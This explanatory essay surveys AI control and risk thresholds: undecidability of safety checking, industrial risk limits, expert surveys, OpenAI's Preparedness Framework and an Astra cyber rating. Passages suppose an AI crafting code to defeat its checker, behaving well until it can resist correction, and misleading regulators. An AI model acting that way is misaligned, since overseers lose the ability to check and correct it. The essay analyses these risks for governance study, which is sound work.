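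The proof does not depend on intelligence and applies equally to ordinary programming languages. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are still confident in using their phones. They consider it "not obvious" that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, but their theorem does not settle the question.

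### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it is still possible to judge a particular program, such as one that prints today's date and stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but stress that it concerns arbitrary systems. Engineers could instead build systems from components they have proved safe, combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

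Melo and colleagues give the example of a filter. A model that always finishes running passes each answer to a second program, the judge. If the judge rejects the answer, the system gives a safe default answer instead. The combined system therefore gives only answers that pass the judge's check, whatever the model does. But someone still has to write a judge that recognises every harmful answer. An AI agent also acts repeatedly, using the results of earlier actions, so a judge that checks one answer at a time may miss harm done by a series of actions.

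A limit on the number of steps can guarantee that an agent stops, which makes its behaviour checkable in principle, but there may be too many possible inputs to check in practice. At 8 bits a character, for example, there are 2³²⁰ (about 10⁹⁶) possible 40-character messages, more than any computer could test.

At a forum in Seoul in September 2026, Yampolskiy described many current safeguards as "after-the-fact filtering", according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026). He would not call this control, which he thinks requires understanding a system well enough to predict its specific actions. That is a demanding standard, since employers and governments control many outcomes without being able to predict what each person will do.

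A checker can also refuse any program that it cannot show to be safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether they may run. The results depend on the rule:

| Rule | Can a checker eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
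| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes, but some checks take almost the whole time limit |

A gatekeeper can catch every program that performs a forbidden action by running it in isolation and watching long enough, but no amount of watching can show that every safe program will stay safe. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

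Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still have a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, though the list will omit some harmless programs. Any reliable rulebook of n bits leaves out a compliant program of about n bits, so a longer rulebook can cover more compliant programs but never all of them. A regulator may find this acceptable. It would lose some useful systems, but it would not have to approve a system just because nobody had found anything wrong with it.

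In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker and is not typical of programs in general. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about an AI trying to get harmful code past its overseers, because it might design its programs to defeat the checker.

Systems that change are harder still. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out, a safety certificate for one version does not carry over to the next. Someone would have to repeat the check after every change, while the new version was already acting. A developer could instead hold back each new version until it passed its tests, but that would not work for a system that rewrites itself while running.

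Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted, checkable systems would be very useful, because problems such as epidemics and climate change need general programs with rich information about the world. No theorem supports this judgement. Yampolskiy, who is more pessimistic about control, thinks narrow tools could provide much of AI's benefit, and cites protein folding as an example.

The undecidability argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect test for every AI. It provides no estimate of how likely harm is. An institution can still keep a risk within a limit without a perfect test if it can reject systems it cannot assess.

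### Ordinary institutions and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but reject treating it like a separate species. They think people and organisations will mostly remain in control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Their methods of control include audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

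They also expect change to be slow. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry but expects AI's effects to take decades to arrive, because there are so many bottlenecks between what AI can do and its effects.

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, however, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also makes this point. Its argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while its argument about misuse rests on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how much societies invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

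Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is cybersecurity. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, societies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and got better at fixing them, rather than restricting computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them for free, but they have become important to defence. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

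They think restrictions on models are a weaker defence, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, though they accept that a few months could help defenders prepare. They also admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at these. This is a serious weakness in their position, because a government that is too slow to restrict a dangerous model may also be too slow to protect its hospitals from one.

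Critics of Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the past is a good guide. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts their argument about jobs but thinks AI's risks are abnormal, because AI can gain abilities that even its developers did not expect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier ones. It also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

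The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, because a developer can use a model to improve its successor without waiting for the rest of the economy. The examples of resilience also come from societies that survived the first attacks and learned from them. Some losses might not involve an attack at all. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually come to depend on AI until they could not realistically take back important decisions, with no single incident to warn them.

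### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who agree that control is a precondition for pursuing AI's benefits may disagree about what has to happen, and when.

The strictest reading requires someone to show that a system can be controlled before anyone builds it. Yampolskiy applies this to superintelligence and says developers should have to prove their products safe "under all circumstances". Because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, he accepts that his rule amounts to a ban. He would leave existing AI in use and regulate narrow tools as little as possible.

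The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a similar demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the organisers' own poll, 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

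Scientific consensus is an easier standard to meet than proof, since scientists could agree that a method was reliable enough without claiming it was perfect. But the statement does not define how broad the consensus must be or who would decide whether it exists. The standard is also subject to Collingridge's dilemma, because until someone builds a superintelligence, scientists will have to judge whether it is controllable from theory and from experience with weaker systems.

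On a more permissive reading, developers may proceed as long as they show at each step that their safeguards are adequate for the next. This is closest to Amodei's position. He wants compulsory testing and a slower pace of development, but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. When Mowshowitz asks for a better safety case, he is in effect asking Amodei to meet this standard.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that such work might never end. They expect companies and governments to give AI systems more and more access, until some systems could cause a loss of control if anything went badly wrong. Even perfectly aligned systems might malfunction, so people would need to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely, using monitoring, limited permissions and emergency plans.

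The step-by-step approach works only if each step gives warning of problems at the next. Engineers can test a bridge with heavier and heavier lorries if it bends before it breaks. A model that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction would give little or no such warning.

The most permissive reading is that societies may use AI before anyone has shown that it is controllable, provided they can limit and repair the harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to this view, though they also want people to build defences in advance. Societies have handled many technologies this way, and it lets them learn from real problems instead of imagined ones, but it fails when the harm is permanent.

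A person can reasonably apply a different standard of control to each kind of harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish minor deviations, which are fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. Relying on repair is sensible for minor deviations but would be reckless for extinction. However, one general-purpose model might be capable of all three, so people who agree on this principle could still disagree about which standard a particular model has to meet.

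### What evidence would move each side?

Amodei's view is hard to test because he can attribute almost any failure to bad choices. The most relevant evidence against it would be repeated failures by careful developers, especially if methods that worked on one generation of models stopped working on the next. Anthropic could make its promise to stop more credible by specifying in advance which results would make it stop. Mowshowitz should become more optimistic if a developer could explain why its safeguards would still work on a system more intelligent than its overseers, and the explanation survived outside criticism.

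A long record of safe use would probably not persuade Yampolskiy that very capable AI can be controlled, because a single failure could be final. He would have more reason to change his mind if researchers could predict the specific actions of a very capable general system, or prove that it would stay within set limits as it changed. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one working counterexample would refute it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* includes scientific consensus among its conditions, but its signatories would still have to agree on when scientists had reached one.

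Narayanan and Kapoor's position is easier to test. If public models catch up with the best ones within months, dangerous abilities will soon reach many more people, and researchers can see whether the damage grows. Their case would be much weaker if attackers kept succeeding against well-funded defenders with good tools. If several generations of more capable models spread widely and well-funded defences held, critics such as Thompson would have less reason to support extraordinary restrictions to prevent misuse. Researchers would learn much less about loss of control from this, because a system that people could no longer correct might appear only once.

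## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an institution or society has decided to accept. An AI developer accepts some risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it quantifies that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a release that increases the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. At the time, developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have used such limits for decades.

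### How to state a limit

The simplest limit is a yearly probability of a given harm to one person. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a plant's risk is "unacceptable" if its yearly chance of killing a given member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if that chance is below 1 in a million.

A limit of this kind can fail to account for disasters that kill many people at once. Suppose AI had a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, and everyone in the world was equally likely to be among them. With 8 billion people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 800,000 a year, only just above the level that the UK nuclear industry treats as broadly acceptable. Yet few people would accept a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths.

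Many regulators therefore set separate limits for societal risk, often as a curve on an F/N diagram. The curve shows the maximum frequency (F) allowed for accidents that kill N or more people. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years. The permitted frequency falls by a factor of 10,000 when the death toll rises by a factor of 100, because the Dutch are especially averse to large accidents.

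Between the two UK limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained the test to its inspectors of chemical sites in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn. The operator must say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't done so. High cost is a good reason only if it is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and the guidance mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten times the benefit. At that limit, an operator would have to buy a £16 million safety system that it expected to save one life.

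Under ALARP, a company that has met its risk limit must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. Critics call this vague and say it can stifle innovation. It also depends on estimates that AI developers would struggle to provide, such as how many lives a better filter would save. HSE partly avoided this problem by making operators follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates.

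The British system was weaker on societal risk. Under this guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. That would be a serious gap for AI, because the worst AI risks could kill a great many people at once even if each person's average annual risk were fairly low.

### What other industries accept

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare risk management in four older industries, including nuclear power. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes.

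| Event | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core, US | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Damage to a reactor's core, France | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| Large radioactive release, US | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| A catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane, US | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | FAA |
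| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant, UK | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Koessler and colleagues |

A hundred reactors that only just met the US limit for core damage would together have about one such accident per century. The aviation figure applies to each failure condition separately, so an aeroplane with 100 catastrophic failure conditions could have a total risk of up to 1 in 10 million per flight hour. "Catastrophic" here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

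The FAA treats the aviation number as a guideline, and meeting it counts as evidence for approval but may not be enough. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

The acceptable risk of accidents that kill many people differs enormously between industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator that wanted to copy other industries would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

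Most regulators nevertheless seem to have chosen their limits by copying. Some have looked instead at the risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving. A few have compared costs and benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, used aviation to work out how much benefit, measured by company revenue, an activity must bring to outweigh one expected death. That measure would work badly for AI, since a developer's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery made with its model.

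### Why AI has no comparable figures

Engineers measure how often a new aeroplane's parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide, rather than flying it for a billion hours before it is sold. If each of two independent units fails once in about 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. The calculation depends on accurate failure rates and on the units failing independently, so analysts also look for a common cause, such as a fire, that could disable both.

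AI developers have no such failure rates for the worst harms. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Researchers also understand little about why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists and on society's weak points.

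AI safeguards also may not fail independently. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so a trick that defeats one will probably defeat the other. Attackers also look for the weakest safeguard, so these failures are less random than a valve's.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Because the risk itself is so hard to estimate, most AI thresholds use something easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types:

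| Type | Example | Recommended use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | A release may not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points | Informing decisions and helping to set capability thresholds | Risk estimates are unreliable |
| Capability threshold | A model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Main trigger for extra safeguards | Risk also depends on who has access and how well society is defended |
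| Compute threshold | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU's AI Act | First filter for models that need a closer look | Computing power is a very rough guide to capability, and a rougher one to risk |

They see several advantages in risk thresholds. A limit on deaths or economic damage concerns what society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. The same limit can also apply to different dangers. Without a common limit, a developer might unknowingly accept ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Finally, a regulator can set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, so the rule does not require specific safeguards that may soon be out of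 date.

The main objection to risk limits is that the estimates are too poor to support them. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that no developer could foresee or should have to prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, as courts do when they limit which of the harms people cause they are liable for. They concede that agreeing on an acceptable level of risk will be very hard, but developers already choose one implicitly with each release.

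They advise setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. Suppose a regulator will accept an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. If analysts expect 20 groups to attempt one each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. The analysts then look for the level of biological skill at which a model's help would raise the chance of success by more than this. That level becomes the capability threshold, which still has to be turned into tests.

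This still requires risk estimates. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, a model could stay just below the capability threshold and still create ten times the permitted risk. But people make the difficult estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, and can revise it as they learn more. Koessler and colleagues recognise the weakness of these estimates and say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved.

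A risk threshold also needs a baseline. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. But it is unclear whether a developer should compare its model with a world without AI or with one where its competitors' models are already available. With the second baseline, every developer could say that its own model adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising.

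Capability thresholds have become more established since 2024. Koessler and colleagues knew of three developers that had published them: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By August 2025, all three developers' policies included commitments to pause under some conditions. The EU's AI Act, still forthcoming when Koessler and colleagues wrote, has become law, while the US has rescinded an executive order that used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. There are also more numerical estimates of AI risk, but they still rely mostly on expert judgement, so the main reason for preferring capability thresholds remains.

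### What experts want from thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how thresholds for advanced AI should work. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

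| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed (strict rule) | 0.00 |
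| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about deployment (1.22), but had no collective view on making them binding, mainly because the risk estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues take a similar position, though the agreement is not fully independent because Schuett co-wrote both works. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted that they were.

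People who worked in the private sector were less keen than everyone else on the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33 for the others). They were roughly neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70).

### Proposals for intolerable risks

Some scientists would rule out certain capabilities altogether. Schuett and colleagues use "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Their main example is a March 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under its proposals, no AI system should:

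- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines

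Red lines avoid the problem of estimating probabilities, and the surveyed experts strongly supported pausing development and deployment when a model crosses one (1.27). But the lines use words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", so two honest evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed one. Someone would still have to decide how much help with a weapon is substantial.

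### What 272 experts think the risks are

A society needs some idea of the present level of risk, whatever level it chooses to accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries as part of an MIT project. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

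The survey covered 24 categories of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each category they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

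Experts estimated, on average, that 18 of the 24 risk categories would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new AI safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. Inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no category fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

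A steady risk of 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 200 times the US limit for core damage in one reactor. But the survey covers all the AI in the world, and a hundred reactors at the US limit would together have about a 1% chance of core damage each year, which is not far below 2.1%. The larger difference is in severity, because a damaged reactor core may harm nobody outside the plant.

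The survey's definition of catastrophe is also very broad. It covers both a financial loss of $100 billion, from which a society could recover, and a million deaths, which are permanent. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from the $10 billion used in a pilot study because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They accept that the harms on their scale may not be equally bad.

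Combining the 18 estimates would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and one disaster might trigger another. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

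The estimates could easily be too high. Between 34 and 163 people rated each category. They chose the categories in which they considered themselves experts, which may be the ones that worry them most. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for catastrophes with a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths.

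Even the lowest of those forecasts, 0.01%, looks high by industrial standards. Spread over ten years, it is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the frequency the British transport rules accept for accidents with 1,000 deaths, and the death toll would be 800,000 times larger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, concludes that most risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Most would still consider the risk of mass deaths intolerable if the experts' estimates were many times too high. The conclusion is less certain for financial losses and for harms such as false information, where the industrial limits offer little guidance.

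### Who should set the level?

The people most exposed to AI's risks have little say over them. In the MIT survey, experts rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A developer that takes a risk keeps much of the profit if it succeeds, while other people bear most of any harm that results. A developer that slows down to be careful bears the burden itself, even though everyone benefits.

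This is the main reason for not letting companies choose the level. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to choose a limit that is good for society, though they consider limits set by companies better than none. Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies then have to show that they meet the standard. AI has instead relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

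Britain faced a similar question over nuclear power in the 1980s. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He thought people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety regulation worked. On his recommendation, the Health and Safety Executive published its guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

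A common reply is that regulators don't know enough about AI to do the job. They have less access to the models than developers do, and checking a developer's risk estimate takes a lot of expertise. A regulator that misunderstands the technology might ban something harmless or approve something dangerous. The public may know even less, and some experts in the Oxford survey doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

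Whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster is worth the benefits depends mostly on values, and knowing how to train a model gives nobody a special right to decide. Estimating whether a particular model stays within that limit does require technical knowledge. Regulators can leave the first estimate to the developer, demand the evidence behind it and ask outside specialists to check it, much as the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made operators explain why they had not done more to reduce risk. But if the regulator can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, the developer is in effect still deciding how much risk is acceptable.

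Governments also have their own interests, such as staying ahead of rival countries, which may be one reason the surveyed experts did not want them to set thresholds alone. Even a well-informed regulator with wide public support would represent only its own country, but an AI-assisted attack could kill people in countries that had no part in choosing the threshold.

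## Which indicators show whether a risk is within its limit?

To judge whether an AI model is within a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, developers measure things they can observe, such as how well the model writes attack software and how often its safeguards stop it from doing so. Nobody can check the limit directly, because counting disasters would take thousands of years of data and the limit is meant to prevent even the first one. To estimate the risk from these measurements, developers also need an account of how harm happens.

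### Pairing danger signals with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts a method from older industries that uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model could be, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it stops. Developers set thresholds in pairs, so a model that reaches a given KRI threshold must have safeguards that reach the corresponding KCI threshold.

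The method has five steps:

1. Set the risk tolerance.
2. Model the path to harm. Analysts break a scenario into steps, from an attacker gaining access to the model to the final damage, and estimate how likely each step is.
3. Choose a test that reveals when a model could make an important step much easier.
4. Work out how well the safeguards must perform, once a model passes that test, to keep the residual risk within the tolerance.
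5. Measure both indicators throughout training and after release, and put development on hold if the safeguards fall short.

For the third step, Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A benchmark built from such tasks would have a clear real-world meaning, which most benchmarks lack.

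Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. If a model becomes more capable and the tolerance stays the same, the safeguards have to improve. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they can adjust only how capable the model is.

They also give a fictional example that pairs a test score with a required safeguard. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the links between scores, safeguards and risk well.

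The safeguards in that pair concern containment, which covers both theft of the model and its escape. A developer also needs KCIs for deployment, such as the number of conversations each month in which users jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules). A third set of KCIs covers what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. One such KCI is the share of a neural network's components whose workings researchers can explain. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. This gap matters more as models improve, because a developer can no longer point to low scores on tests of dangerous ability and must rely entirely on its safeguards.

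Some key risk indicators track conditions outside the company, such as how much criminals use AI models or whether someone has released a tool that makes an existing model better at hacking. Changes in these conditions can raise a model's risk after its release, even if the developer changes nothing.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure but no probabilities. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level in an area if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route, and the Critical level if it could create a route with no precedent.

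| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
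| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for biological and cyber risks, safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

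OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. If the results are unclear, it can add slower work such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs all the evidence and advises the company's leadership, so no score triggers a decision automatically. OpenAI also chooses how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform.

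The framework therefore has KRIs and KCIs, but no numerical tolerance from which to derive the KCI thresholds. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same results show that they do.

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed any model at Critical. It had treated the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. GPT-5.6 could find flaws and pieces of attacks, but in tests it could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own.

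OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the new rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also started from an ordinary user account on a well-defended operating system and gained full control. These trials are more convincing than the perfect score because they closely match the definition of Critical.

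The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret because OpenAI does not state what refusal rate it required. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its framework called for halting further development until it had. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI was therefore still working out the required safeguards as the model approached the threshold. Campos and colleagues recommend setting both the threshold and its safeguards before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to accept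 whatever safeguards are ready.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In it, OpenAI explains that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible response to weak tests, but it means a High rating doesn't always show that a model has the dangerous ability.

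### A worked example

An example shows how much evidence a numerical limit would require. Suppose a regulator will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model's help leads to a successful catastrophic attack. Analysts expect 50 capable attackers a year and estimate that a model without safeguards would raise each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000.

Without safeguards, the added risk is 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 a year, which is 500 times the tolerance. The safeguards can therefore let through at most 1 attempt in 500. The KRI threshold is the level of ability that gives attackers this much help, and the KCI threshold is that maximum failure rate.

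Testers can check the failure rate by attacking the safeguards many times. If they see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a safeguard with a failure rate of p survives n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

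since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A limit of 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 trials without a failure. If the model gives attackers ten times as much help, the safeguards have to be ten times better and the test ten times longer.

| | Help worth 1 in 1,000 | Help worth 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra successful attacks a year, unguarded | 0.05 | 0.5 |
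| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Trials needed without a failure | About 1,500 | About 15,000 |

Safeguards that only just meet the limit will usually fail this test. Even safeguards with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, half the limit, have only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 14,000. The regulator could allow one failure instead, but the test would then need about 2,400 trials.

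Astra refused 91.5% of the test requests, so 8.5% got past the model, about 42 times the limit in this example. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose difficult requests and refusal is only one layer of its defences. To meet the limit, other layers, such as programs that scan conversations for signs of hacking, would have to stop about 98% of what the model let through, assuming that the layers fail independently.

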